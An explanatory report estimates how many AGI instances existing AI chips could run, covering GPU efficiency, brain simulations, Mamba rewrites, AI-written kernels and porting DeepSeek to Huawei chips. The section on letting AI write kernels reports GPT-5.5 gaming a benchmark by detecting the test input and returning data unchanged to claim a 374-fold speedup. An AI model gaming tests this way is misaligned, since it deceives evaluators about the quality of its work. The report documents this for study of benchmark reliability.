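Whether existing chips can run a new kind of AI is a different question from whether they can run it fast enough to be useful, though people often confuse the two. A GPU is programmable, so with enough memory it can run any algorithm that a computer can run, though some other AI chips are less flexible. If the data doesn't fit in the GPU's own memory, the program can fetch it from other chips or from a disk, which takes longer. The number of AGIs that existing chips could support depends on how much longer. An AGI that needed a thousand chips and a year to do an hour's worth of thinking would run on existing hardware,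 but too slowly to do anybody's job.

### How a GPU gets its speed

An H100 has 16,896 ordinary cores, according to *H100 white paper*, a summary of its specifications. Each core can multiply two numbers and add a third nearly 1.8 billion times a second. So many cores fit on one chip because each group of 32 shares the circuits that select the next instruction. All the cores in a group carry out that instruction at once, each on its own numbers.

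The chip also has 528 tensor cores, which only multiply matrices (rectangular grids of numbers). A tensor core does about 1,000 operations per tick, compared with two for an ordinary core. This is possible because matrix multiplication uses each number many times. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes two billion operations on two million numbers, so the chip does a thousand operations for each number it fetches.

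The datasheet from NVIDIA (2023) lists 1,979 trillion operations per second for matrix work on 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes that half of the numbers are zeros in a fixed pattern, which the chip can skip. For ordinary matrices the speed is half that, about 989 trillion, which this report rounds to 10^15 for one H100e. The ordinary cores perform 67 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, and the memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes per second.

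### The roofline model

Engineers use these numbers to predict how fast a program can run. Their usual tool is the roofline model, whose graph looks like a sloping roof that levels off:

speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

"Operations per byte" is the number of arithmetic operations a program does for each byte it fetches from memory. An H100 needs about 295 (989 / 3.35) to keep its tensor cores busy, and 20 to keep its ordinary cores busy. Below those levels, the cores sit idle part of the time, waiting for data from memory.

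On an H100, three kinds of work have very different efficiency losses:

| Kind of work | Speed on an H100, operations per second | Efficiency loss | Instances left of 160 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 9.9 × 10^14 | 1 | 160 million |
| Ordinary vector arithmetic (the same operation on a long list of numbers) | 6.7 × 10^13 | 15 | 11 million |
| One operation for each byte fetched | 3.4 × 10^12 | 300 | 500,000 |

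Newer chips would give much the same results, because their arithmetic and memory speeds have risen by similar factors. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do about 2.5 times as much arithmetic per second as an H100 and fetch about 2.4 times as many bytes from memory.

The loss depends on how programmers arrange the work as well as on the algorithm. If an LLM stores each weight in two bytes and serves only one user, it does two operations per weight, or one per byte, which puts it in the bottom row of the table. Serving 300 users in one batch raises this to 300 operations per byte, which brings the LLM close to the top row if we ignore the time spent reading each user's key-value cache.

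Real LLMs don't reach the top row either. Based on the figures in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), they often lose a factor of about 5 in efficiency in training and more than 10 in inference. A new algorithm with a loss of 300 would therefore be less than 30 times as inefficient as LLMs are in inference. The estimate of 78 million instances based on GPT-5's tokens already includes the LLM's loss, so only a new algorithm's extra loss should reduce it.

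### Four hypothetical AGIs

Suppose four AGIs each need 10^14 operations per second to think at human speed and differ only in the kind of work they do.

If the AGI mostly does dense matrix multiplication, existing chips suit it as well as they suit an LLM. Neither the number of instances nor their speed falls much, as long as many instances can share each weight the chip fetches.

Existing chips could run far fewer instances of an AGI that constantly looks things up at random places in memory. GPU memory delivers at least 32 bytes at a time, so if the program needs only a single number, most of those bytes are wasted. An H100 can make at best about 100 billion of these fetches per second. With one operation per fetch, efficiency falls by a factor of over 9,000, which leaves only about 17,000 of the 160 million instances. Each one might still think at human speed if its lookups are independent,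 because its operator could spread them over about a thousand chips. If the location of each lookup depends on the result of the previous one, extra chips don't help, and the AGI also thinks more slowly.

A program with heavy branching keeps choosing between different instructions depending on the data. When the 32 cores in a group need different instructions, the group runs them one at a time while most of its cores wait. In the worst case, only one core in 32 is doing useful work. Such work can't use the tensor cores either, so the loss in throughput could reach a factor of 15 × 32 = 480, which leaves about 330,000 instances. Each instance would probably also run more slowly, since each choice often depends on the result of the last. Programmers can recover some of the loss by sorting the work so that all the cores in a group need the same instruction, which is easier when the chip is running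 many instances.

A long chain of sequential steps would slow each AGI down, but it would not necessarily reduce the total thinking done across all instances. An H100 core needs about four clock cycles before it can use the result of its last operation, so it can do at most about 450 million sequential steps per second. Adding more chips would not make any individual AGI faster. While one instance waits, though, the chip can work on others if its memory has room for them, so the same chips might run ten times as many AGIs, each at a tenth of human speed.

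The brain is some evidence that human-level thought doesn't need very long chains of steps. A signal takes roughly a millisecond or more to get from one neuron to the next, so a second of human thought can contain at most about a thousand such steps in a row. A GPU core can do hundreds of thousands of operations in a millisecond.

### Cannell and Byrnes on memory

Random access and low reuse are the main worries for a brain-like AGI. Jacob Cannell, who writes about the physical limits of brains and computers, thinks GPUs are badly suited to it because they keep memory and logic apart (the von Neumann bottleneck). Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes Cannell's estimate that the GPUs of about 2022 could do 10^15 low-precision operations per second but fetch only about 10^12 bytes, a ratio of 1,000 operations per byte. Older processors had a ratio close to one.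 The brain avoids the problem because each synapse, a connection between two neurons, both stores information and computes with it.

A comment under Byrnes's post, apparently by Cannell, works out what this would mean for a brain in which 10^14 signals cross synapses each second. It makes two separate points:

1. Most possible connections between neurons don't exist. A tensor core has to treat the missing ones as zeros and multiply them anyway, so the brain would need 10^17 operations per second instead of 10^14. At that rate, each AGI takes 100 H100e, and the chips of late 2025 could run 160,000.
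2. GPUs are at their best when they multiply one matrix by another, but a single brain multiplies a matrix by a list of signals and uses each weight only once. At a byte per operation, each AGI needs the memory bandwidth of about 30 H100s. This is the bottom row of the table, with about 500,000 AGIs.

Byrnes replied that an AGI doesn't have to fetch a byte for every synapse. If a person's knowledge takes up 10 gigabytes, as he first estimated, an RTX 4090 could read all of it 100 times a second. He also doubts that the brain consults everything it knows for each thought. A friend's hint can bring back a memory that seeing a painting did not, and nobody would need the hint if the brain searched its whole memory several times a second.

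Byrnes later corrected the figure to 100 gigabytes, which cuts the number of complete readings to 10 per second on that card, or about 33 at an H100's bandwidth. Elsewhere in the post he guesses that a thought takes about 0.3 seconds, so the card could still make three complete readings per thought. If most knowledge is unused at any moment, three readings may well be enough.

The correction reduces the number of AGIs more than their speed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 million of them could hold about 128 million separate minds of 10 gigabytes each, but only about 13 million of 100 gigabytes. Copies with identical knowledge could share one stored version of it, as instances of an LLM do. But Byrnes thinks that a real AGI must keep learning while it works, in which case each copy would gradually learn different things. Operators might limit the extra memory this requires by storing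 one shared original plus whatever each copy has learned since. Whether the chips could still process many copies in one batch would depend on how much of each copy had changed.

Byrnes accepts that a brain may need a lot of spare capacity for learning, because it has to keep track of many unlikely hypotheses in case one turns out to be true. But he guesses that this matters for less than 1% of the brain's activity, and that an AGI could use a much smaller, compressed store for the rest.

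The commenter mainly objects to the compression, because compact storage usually takes more computation to use. For example, a neural network can store a three-dimensional scene in very little space, but it has to use all of its weights to compute a single point, whereas a larger, well-organised table could supply the point after a few lookups. On this view, the brain uses so many synapses because that saves computation, and an AGI that stored the same knowledge in 10 gigabytes would need far more operations.

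Byrnes tested Cannell's argument against GPT-3. He estimated that one forward and backward pass through the model takes about 3 × 10^11 operations, and that the language-related parts of the brain do about 3 × 10^12 during a thought. If these are comparable amounts of thinking, GPT-3 needs a tenth as much computation as the brain, whereas Cannell's argument would lead you to expect it to need more. The commenter's own figures were about 8 × 10^11 for GPT-3 and 3 × 10^12 for the brain, which he considered roughly equal given the uncertainty. He added that the brain learns language from perhaps a hundredth as much data.

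So compact storage doesn't seem to require vastly more computation, at least for language. The comparison is less helpful for an AGI that has to learn quickly on the job, because GPT-3 did all its learning beforehand, from an enormous amount of text.

### Measured speeds

Brain simulations show how well GPUs run programs that are very different from an LLM. Most use spiking neural networks, in which each neuron occasionally sends a pulse, or spike, to thousands of others. The connections are sparse and irregular, so each spike makes the program update numbers scattered around memory, with very little arithmetic for each one.

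The standard test for brain simulation is a model of the tissue under one square millimetre of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth et al., 2025) compares results on many kinds of hardware. In a 2018 study, a single data-centre GPU ran the model 1.8 times slower than real time. By 2023, an RTX 4090 ran it 3.7 times faster than real time, processing about 3.5 billion synaptic signals each second. At its peak speed, the card could have done about 24,000 operations per signal.

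Memory explains only part of this large gap. The program also has to update every neuron 10,000 times per simulated second. One of the leading simulators launches four kernels for each update, and each launch takes at least 2.5 microseconds. The launches alone therefore limit the simulation to about ten times real-time speed, however fast the GPU is. Running several small networks together would spread this overhead across them, so 24,000 is much too pessimistic as a general value for L.

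A purpose-built system of 35 FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can rewire after manufacture, ran the same model 20 times faster than real time. That was 5.4 times faster than a single RTX 4090 gaming card, and the system used about two-thirds as much energy per signal. It needed 35 chips to do this, though each was made with a much older manufacturing process than the RTX 4090.

GPUs do worse on bigger networks because the spikes have to travel between chips. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*, Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) used 32 older V100 GPUs to simulate patches from 32 areas of a macaque's visual cortex, about 15 times slower than real time. They also ran a simpler network on 1,024 A100 GPUs, with about 2.5 billion synapses on each. At that density, a human brain's 100 trillion synapses would fill about 40,000 A100s. An H100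 has somewhat more memory, but all the AI chips that existed in late 2025 could together hold only about 500 human brains simulated this way.

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a network of that size on 18,432 machines of the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. These machines use processors with hundreds of general-purpose cores instead of GPUs, but they had similar trouble. They sustained 2.4 × 10^16 operations per second, about 1.1% of their combined peak, so they lost a factor of about 90. If AGIs had the same loss on AI chips, the number that could run would fall from 160 million to 1.8 million. Within each machine, the speed of delivering spikes depended mainly on memory speed. Messages between machines averaged only 357 bytes, while network links work best with messages of several thousand bytes.

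Feng and colleagues also saved memory. Their model connects neurons at random, so the program can recreate a synapse from a formula when needed instead of storing it. In a smaller test, this and a more compact index cut memory use to 22% of the original. Recreating synapses this way would not work for an AGI whose synapses held what it had learned.

### Chips modelled on neurons

Neuromorphic chips, which imitate the way neurons work, put memory beside the logic, as Cannell recommends. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) ran a model of a fruit fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 15 million connections, on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. The chips were about 3 to 350 times faster than Brian 2, a standard simulator running on conventional hardware, with the biggest advantage when few neurons were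 firing. When all the neurons fired often, the chips ran slower than real time. Brian 2 wasn't running on a GPU, so the experiment doesn't show how neuromorphic chips compare with GPUs.

*A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) compares a neuromorphic SpiNNaker2 chip with an RTX 4070 gaming card. SpiNNaker2 took 5 to 12 microseconds per step, 100 to 1,000 times faster than the card. But the whole network was small enough to fit on one SpiNNaker2 chip, so the GPU had little to compute at each step and probably spent most of its time on fixed overhead such as launching kernels. The SpiNNaker2 system also used 10 to 100 times more energy than the GPU system to communicate with the hardware.

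Neuromorphic chips are also short of memory, because there is little room for it beside the logic. The fly's brain took up 12 Loihi 2 chips, with about 1.25 million connections per chip. An A100 held 2,000 times as many in the experiments by Golosio and colleagues, though it is a much larger chip. Replacing GPUs with today's neuromorphic chips would therefore not make room for many more AGIs.

All of these programs imitate neurons one at a time, which an AGI need not do. Byrnes draws an analogy with emulators of the Super Nintendo, a games console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to reproduce the console perfectly had trouble reaching full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, but less exact emulators had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. Byrnes guesses that an AGI written directly for chips would likewise need perhaps a hundred times less computation than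 a simulation of neurons, but he doesn't justify the number.

Programs can sometimes do without a lot of detail, and a recent fly simulation is a small example. *FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) simulates a male fruit fly's entire nervous system, with 166,700 neurons, on one cheap FPGA. At 41 bits per neuron, the record of the neurons' states was slightly too big for the chip's fast internal memory, and keeping it in external memory would have required nearly seven times the available bandwidth. Ye cut the record to 24 bits per neuron, and the simulation then ran slightly faster than real time on most inputs. Only 42% of the individual spikes still matched those of the full-precision version, but when Ye used the network to recognise handwritten digits, its answers were unchanged for all 10,000 test images.

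## Whether a new algorithm would suit existing chips

Byrnes's forecast requires the GPUs that now run LLMs to be good at running a quite different algorithm. When he published *Foom & Doom 1* in 2025, a reader asked in the comments whether an algorithm far from today's neural networks would need new hardware. Byrnes answered that GPUs wouldn't be the best possible chips for it but would work well enough after some software work. He pointed out that GPUs were originally designed for graphics, and that people already use them for many kinds of AI other than deep neural networks.

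Another commenter also expected that programmers could translate any new design into a form that ran efficiently on GPUs. But someone would have to think of the translation and carry it out, which might take years if the original version was very inefficient.

Byrnes expects programmers to do this work early, while the new approach still looks unimportant. He also thinks only 0 to 30 person-years of research separate the approach's first impressive results from superintelligence, so a translation that took hundreds of person-years would have to be nearly finished when those results appeared.

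### Researchers pick ideas that run on the chips they have

Hooker (2020) argued in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time handled matrix multiplication badly. Neural networks became mainstream only after researchers ran them on gaming GPUs in the 2000s. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores for a network that recognised cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

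Chips also influenced the design of today's LLMs. Until 2017 most language models were recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time and can't start a step until the previous one is finished. *Scaling Recurrent Neural Network Language Models* (2015) reports that very large recurrent networks trained efficiently on GPUs only if researchers simplified the network and the training method as far as possible.

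*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) then introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all LLMs. A transformer compares all the tokens of a training text with each other at once. For a text of n tokens, a recurrent layer needs n steps in a row, whereas a transformer layer needs a fixed number however long the text is. The smaller of the paper's two models beat every earlier system on a standard English–German translation test, using about a seventh of the training computation of Google's previous recurrent system. So the transformer won both because it suited GPUs and because it needed less arithmetic.

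But Vaswani and colleagues did have GPUs in mind when they chose the transformer's details. Two methods of comparing tokens were in common use, and in theory they needed similar amounts of arithmetic. They chose the one that could be written as matrix multiplication, because it was much faster in practice. That method gave worse results when the model used a long list of numbers to represent each token, so they added a scaling factor to correct this.

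A more recent design, Mamba, came even more directly from the layout of a GPU. It belongs to a family of recurrent models that carry a summary of the text, called the state, from one token to the next. Earlier models in the family updated the state by the same rule at every token. This made them worse at language, but researchers kept the rule fixed because that allowed a fast shortcut. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, let the rule depend on the token, which meant giving up the shortcut.

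Mamba's designers recovered the speed by planning the computation around the GPU's two kinds of memory, a large slow one and a small fast one on the chip itself. Their kernel loads the model's parameters into the fast memory, does all the updates there and writes only the final outputs back. During training it recomputes the intermediate states, because storing them would take too much time and memory. *Technologies on Effectiveness and Efficiency* (2025) reports a 20- to 40-fold speedup. Mamba models with about 3 billion parameters matched transformers twice their size.

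An idea that runs badly on GPUs is therefore likely to be neglected for years, as neural networks were, or to be adapted to GPUs before it reaches the public. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that AI chips are strengthening this effect, because they run transformers so well that researchers may neglect designs that would be better in the long run. This could delay AGI, but it also makes the first AGI less likely to need new chips.

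If a developer trained an AGI on existing chips, those chips can run it, but not necessarily in large numbers. Suppose an AGI learns as a person does, from 30 years of experience, and its developer fits this into three months. Training then runs at 120 times human speed, so the same cluster could run only 120 copies at human speed. If the algorithm suited the chips so badly that this took all 1.74 million H100e that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, the whole world's stock could have run about 1,100 copies.

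### Ideas from brains and unusual hardware

The brain's algorithm evolved on neurons, so it has never had to run well on a GPU. Researchers who copied it would have to test their ideas on the chips they had, but the first tests might not rule out many algorithms that run poorly on those chips. Byrnes expects progress towards AGI to come from people experimenting with toy models. A toy model can waste 99% of a GPU's speed without much trouble, and the inefficiency would become a problem only when somebody tried to make the model bigger.

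Geoffrey Hinton describes a more extreme possibility, called mortal computation, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023). Ordinary chips are made so precisely that the same program gives the same results on all of them. Mortal computation would give this up to save energy. An analog chip, which computes with continuously varying signals, could learn to use the quirks of its own components. What it learned would work only on that chip and would be lost when the chip failed. A second chip could learn to imitate the first one's outputs, but Hinton compares this to education and calls it slow and painful.

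Analog chips already have a milder version of this problem. Their components vary slightly in size, and neural networks trained on ordinary computers performed much worse when moved to these chips, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Overcomes Stumbling Block on Brain-Inspired Hardware*. A team led by Friedemann Zenke and Johannes Schemmel found a way around this in 2022.

*Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that AGI may require hardware of this kind. If so, AGI couldn't run on existing chips, and new chips wouldn't suddenly increase the number of AGIs either, because each chip would have to be trained separately. Forecasts of a large AGI population would then be wrong, however quickly companies could make the chips.

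Mortal computation is a real possibility, but Hinton, its best-known advocate, thinks digital computers are probably far better at acquiring knowledge. Thousands of identical copies of a digital model can train on different data and then average what they have learned. Digital chips can also use backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, which works better in large systems than any learning method yet found for analog hardware.

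### How much inefficiency the stock could absorb

The reader who questioned Byrnes also suggested a partial answer. If the new algorithm needed far less computation than LLMs do, it might not matter much that GPUs ran it badly. Rearranging the formula for the number of instances gives the largest efficiency loss (L) that still leaves room for N of them:

L = S / (r × N)

This assumes that the AGI's owner can use every chip. With the roughly 40 million H100e of late 2026, the limits are:

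| Speed one instance needs | 1 million instances | 100 million instances | 10 billion instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 FLOP/s | 4,000 | 40 | too few chips |
| 10^14 FLOP/s (Byrnes) | 400 | 4 | too few chips |
| 10^15 FLOP/s (Carlsmith) | 40 | too few chips | too few chips |
| As much as GPT-5 in 2025 | 190 | 1.9 | too few chips |

The last row starts from GPT-5's actual speed on the chips, so it shows how much worse the new algorithm could suit them than an LLM does.

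Existing chips could run a million AGIs even if the algorithm suited them very poorly. An algorithm that did only one operation for each byte it fetched would run at a three-hundredth of an H100's full speed, but on Byrnes's figure the chips could still run 1.3 million instances of it. Even a milder mismatch would rule out a hundred million instances. If the algorithm had to use a GPU's ordinary cores instead of its tensor cores, it would run 15 times slower, and the chips could run only about 27 million. Ten billion instances would be too many even if the algorithm suited the chips perfectly, unless each needed less than 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, a twenty-fifth of Byrnes's figure.

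Cost would limit the number of instances before the supply of chips did. If an instance needs 10^14 FLOP/s and the chips suit the algorithm perfectly, an H100 can run ten instances. At the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 an hour, each instance would cost 27 cents an hour. If the chips were about 180 times less efficient, each instance would cost $50 an hour. If they were 400 times less efficient, a million instances would occupy every AI chip in the world and cost $110 an hour each, before the extra demand pushed up rents. A developer might pay that for AI research, but most office work is worth less than that.

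Existing chips could therefore run millions of AGIs even if the algorithm suited them much less well than LLMs do. Running hundreds of millions would require an algorithm that suits the chips almost as well as LLMs do, or one that programmers could rewrite until it did.

### Rewriting an algorithm for the tensor cores

Mamba is an example of an algorithm that was successfully rewritten to suit existing chips better. Gu and Dao had carefully designed the first version around the GPU's memory, but its updates couldn't use the tensor cores, as *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) explains. In 2024 they released Mamba-2, which expresses most of the work as matrix multiplication, the operation tensor cores are built for.

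In a simplified version of the model, the state h is a single number. At each token t, the model keeps a fraction a of the old state and adds the new input x, multiplied by b. The output y is the new state multiplied by c:

h_t = a_t h_(t−1) + b_t x_t

y_t = c_t h_t

This looks as if it must run one step at a time. But if the state starts at zero, substituting the first equation into the second gives the first three outputs directly:

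y_1 = c_1 b_1 x_1

y_2 = c_2 a_2 b_1 x_1 + c_2 b_2 x_2

y_3 = c_3 a_3 a_2 b_1 x_1 + c_3 a_3 b_2 x_2 + c_3 b_3 x_3

Every output is now a weighted sum of the inputs, and the program can work out all the weights without using any earlier state. It can therefore put the weights in a matrix M and calculate every output at once as y = Mx.

For a text of n tokens, M has n² entries, which is too many if the text is long, so Mamba-2 divides the text into chunks. It uses matrix multiplication within each chunk and passes the state from one chunk to the next, as *Swimba* (2026) describes. With chunks of 64 tokens, a text of 8,192 tokens would need 128 steps in a row instead of 8,192. The matrix method does more arithmetic in total, but on circuits that are about 15 times faster. *Visual Mamba* (2024) reports that Mamba-2 is two to eight times as fast as the first Mamba's kernel.

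The rewrite changed the algorithm slightly. The first Mamba could shrink different parts of the state at different rates, but Mamba-2 multiplies the whole state by one number at each step. An AGI's programmers might have to make similar compromises. They could also accept a higher r in exchange for a lower L, since the number of instances depends only on their product.

The trick fails if the fraction a_3 depends on the state h_2, because the program then can't calculate the weights in advance. Older recurrent networks such as the LSTM (long short-term memory) had this dependence. *Were RNNs All We Needed?* (2024) removed it, which let the networks train in parallel, and the simplified versions still did surprisingly well on a range of tasks. Nobody can know yet whether an AGI's algorithm could also be changed to suit the chip with little loss of performance.

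Networks with sparse, irregular connections are harder to adapt. Hooker gives the example of unstructured pruning, which deletes the individual weights that matter least, wherever they are in the network. This compresses a network very well, but the chips and kernels of 2020 couldn't take advantage of it. If the tensor cores multiply the deleted weights as zeros, they do ten times as much work as necessary when one weight in ten is left, and a thousand times as much when one in a thousand is left. Skipping the zeros means using the ordinary cores, which reduces performance by a factor of 15 to 300 or more.

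An H100 can skip zeros that follow a fixed pattern, but the brain's sparse connections are irregular. If an AGI needed connections like that and nobody found a denser equivalent, existing chips might run a million copies but could not run a hundred million.

Hooker also describes capsule networks, an unusual design for image recognition that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and on Google's AI chips, called TPUs. This was partly because the step that determines where each group of neurons sends its results is hard to express as one large matrix multiplication.

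### Letting AI write the kernels

Once researchers have found a suitable form for an algorithm, someone has to write fast kernels for it. Few programmers can do this well, but LLMs have been getting better at it. Most tests compare the LLMs' kernels with PyTorch, the standard software library for neural networks, which relies on kernels that experts have tuned for years. A speedup of 2 means the LLM's kernel runs twice as fast as PyTorch.

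Published speedups range from slightly below 1 to nearly 2,000, mostly because researchers measure them differently. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) retested seven LLMs on KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 problems. Under the usual rules, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had an average speedup of 1.43 over PyTorch. But under those rules, PyTorch ran without using the tensor cores for 32-bit numbers, which any user can switch on with one line of code.

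Some of the speedups also came from exploiting flaws in the tests. One problem asked for a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, but the test data contained no negative numbers. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that detected the test and returned the data unchanged, which scored a speedup of 374. Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests to catch tricks like this and turned on the tensor cores. GPT-5.5's average speedup then fell to 0.88, and none of the seven models beat PyTorch on average.

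Each model in that test wrote five kernels per problem without seeing how fast they ran, and only the fastest correct one counted. An AI agent that can measure a kernel and revise it should do better. *LLM4LLM* (2026) reports results for such an agent on 100 KernelBench problems. The agent's arithmetic mean speedup on an H100 was 16, but a few enormous values inflated it. The geometric mean, which they affect much less, was 2.6. The paper lists a geometric mean of 1.2 for the AI CUDA Engineer, a 2025 system. The new agent's 2.6 may still be too high, since the tests relied on the benchmark's own checks to catch cheating.

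*Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports the largest speedups, 409 to 1,958 times over a PyTorch reference program. Ratios that large probably mean the reference was very slow.

For a new algorithm, though, even 0.88 is a good result. An AI with no chance to revise its work came within about 12% of the speed of kernels that experts had spent years improving. Losing a factor of 1.14 in efficiency would hardly change the number of AGIs that existing chips could run. GPT-5.5 also produced a correct kernel for at least 96% of the problems at every level of difficulty, and developers have released stronger models since. The main weakness of this evidence is that the problems are standard neural-network operations, and LLMs have seen many examples of those. An algorithm unlike anything in the training data would be a harder test.

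A kernel that is fast on one GPU may be slow on another. *KernelBenchX* (2026) ran AI-written kernels on several of Nvidia's GPUs. A kernel's best speedup was typically about twice its worst, and in one case 21 times. On the A100, 18% of the correct kernels were slower than PyTorch, compared with 76% on the L20. An AGI company that wanted to use every GPU it could rent would have to repeat some of the work of optimizing kernels for each type, but AI could do much of that too.

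### Moving a model to another maker's chips

Running a new algorithm on the whole stock of chips would require a separate set of kernels for each company's chips. LLM developers have moved their models from one company's chips to another's, so their experience gives some idea of how long this takes.

Anthropic, which runs Claude on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, announced in 2025 that it would expand its use of Google's TPUs, according to the writer Gwern's *'AI hardware' directory*. A company with enough engineers can therefore keep one model running on three families of chips. DeepSeek's V4 ran slowly on AMD's chips at first, but engineers made it a hundred times faster in 26 days, which means that nearly all of the initial inefficiency was due to software.

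DeepSeek had much more trouble with Huawei's Ascend chips. In 2025 Chinese officials encouraged it to use them instead of Nvidia's, and it tried to train its R2 model on them. The Financial Times reported that the attempt ran into persistent technical problems, and that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and used Huawei's chips only for inference (insideHPC, *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs*, 2025). Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a successful training run either (The Decoder, *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*). The suspected causes were unstable chips, slow links between them and poorer software than Nvidia's (SiliconANGLE, 2025), and rewriting kernels can solve only the software problem.

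Progress since then has been fairly quick:

- **June 2026:** A Huawei-led team carried out post-training, the later stage of training, on DeepSeek's largest V4 model, which has 1.6 trillion weights. It used a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. Chinese chips were still struggling with training in general, as Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, noted at the time.
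- **September 2026:** DeepSeek released Ascend versions of six of its software tools, including its main kernel libraries. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect it to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2027 or 2028.
- **December 2026:** DeepSeek published the program it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model for customers on Huawei's newer Ascend 950. Each user got about 138 tokens per second, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The program also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

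DeepSeek now reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) gives the date as 2027. If that works, DeepSeek will have trained a complete model on Huawei's chips about two years after its first attempt.

AI did some of the rewriting. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper on post-training V4 with Ascend chips, describes an AI agent called AuraKernel that tunes kernels for these chips. For example, it adjusts how a kernel divides its data between the levels of the chip's memory. The agent uses measurements from the real training job instead of small separate tests.

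A better programming language also helped. DeepSeek wrote many of V4's kernels in TileLang, which leaves much of the detailed work to a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for the chip. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that these kernels ran at competitive speeds even with cautious settings. TileLang was among the tools that gained Ascend support in September, so programmers can now write for both makers' chips in one language. Other software is less portable. Ascend's version of vLLM, a popular program for running LLMs, is a separate project with only some of the Nvidia version's features, according to *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026).

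DeepSeek's experience is only partly comparable to the case of AGI. DeepSeek was moving a familiar algorithm to unfamiliar chips, while the first programmers of a new kind of AGI would be working with an unfamiliar algorithm on chips they knew well. But training caused most of DeepSeek's trouble, and running many copies of a finished AGI requires only inference, which worked on Ascend chips in 2025.

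### When new chips would be necessary

For a population of a given size, an AGI that people can copy would need new chips only if all of these things were true:

1. Its algorithm came from outside ordinary AI research, or grew out of models so small that nobody cared how badly they ran.
2. The original version loses more efficiency on existing chips than the stock can absorb. On Byrnes's figure, that means a factor of more than 4 for a hundred million instances, or more than 400 for a million.
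3. No rewritten or simplified version both keeps the AGI's abilities and brings the loss below that limit.
4. If such a version does exist, neither people nor AI can find it and write the kernels before new chips could be ready.

These four conditions are likely to occur together, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent would be a mistake. For example, an algorithm developed on unusual hardware will probably run badly on GPUs, and may be hard to rewrite for the same reason.

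The fourth is the least likely for an AGI that can run on existing chips at all, because the AGI could work on its own kernels. Even with a 1,000-fold loss, the AI chips of late 2026 could run 400,000 instances on Byrnes's figure, and a few thousand of them would make a very large programming team. Each instance would cost about $270 an hour, but if the team cut the loss to 10-fold, the same chips could run 40 million instances.

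## Chips built for one kind of work

Even an algorithm that suits GPUs would have few to run on if companies had already replaced most of their GPUs with more specialised chips. Designers can gain a lot of speed by giving up flexibility. A circuit that does only one operation doesn't need other circuits to select its next operation, so more of the chip's area and electricity can go into arithmetic. But a new algorithm may run badly on such a chip or not at all.

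### From general processors to hardwired models

An ordinary processor (CPU) is the most flexible chip in a data centre. It can run any program, including one full of branches and unpredictable memory lookups, so no new algorithm would make it useless. But it is slow, and an H100 has about 250 times the peak speed of a typical server.

A GPU is less flexible. Heavy branching wastes most of its speed, but it can still run the program.

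Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips put most of their arithmetic into large grids for matrix multiplication, and software plans the movement of data in advance. Control circuits take up about 2% of Google's second TPU, compared with 30% of a typical CPU core. Google reported in 2017 that its first TPU ran neural networks 15 to 30 times faster than the CPUs and GPUs of the time. GPUs have since gained their own matrix-multiplication units, called tensor cores, and Amazon claims only 30–40% better value for Trainium2 than for GPUs. An AGI based on matrix multiplication would run well on these chips once programmers had ported it, but an AGI with sparse, irregular connections would probably run even worse on them than on a GPU.

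In April 2026, Vahdat's *Our eighth generation TPUs* announced separate versions of Google's newest TPU for training (TPU 8t) and inference (TPU 8i). The first TPU could only do inference, although Quartz (2026) reports that a single chip handled both jobs in every earlier generation. In November Google added two more systems. Its *Tensor Processing Units* describes the TPU 8i Max as a system for very long contexts and the TPU 8tx as one for secure, confidential inference. The 8tx has different host processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. Its name suggests that Google is using its training chip for inference. If so, the training and inference versions differ more in efficiency than in what they can do.

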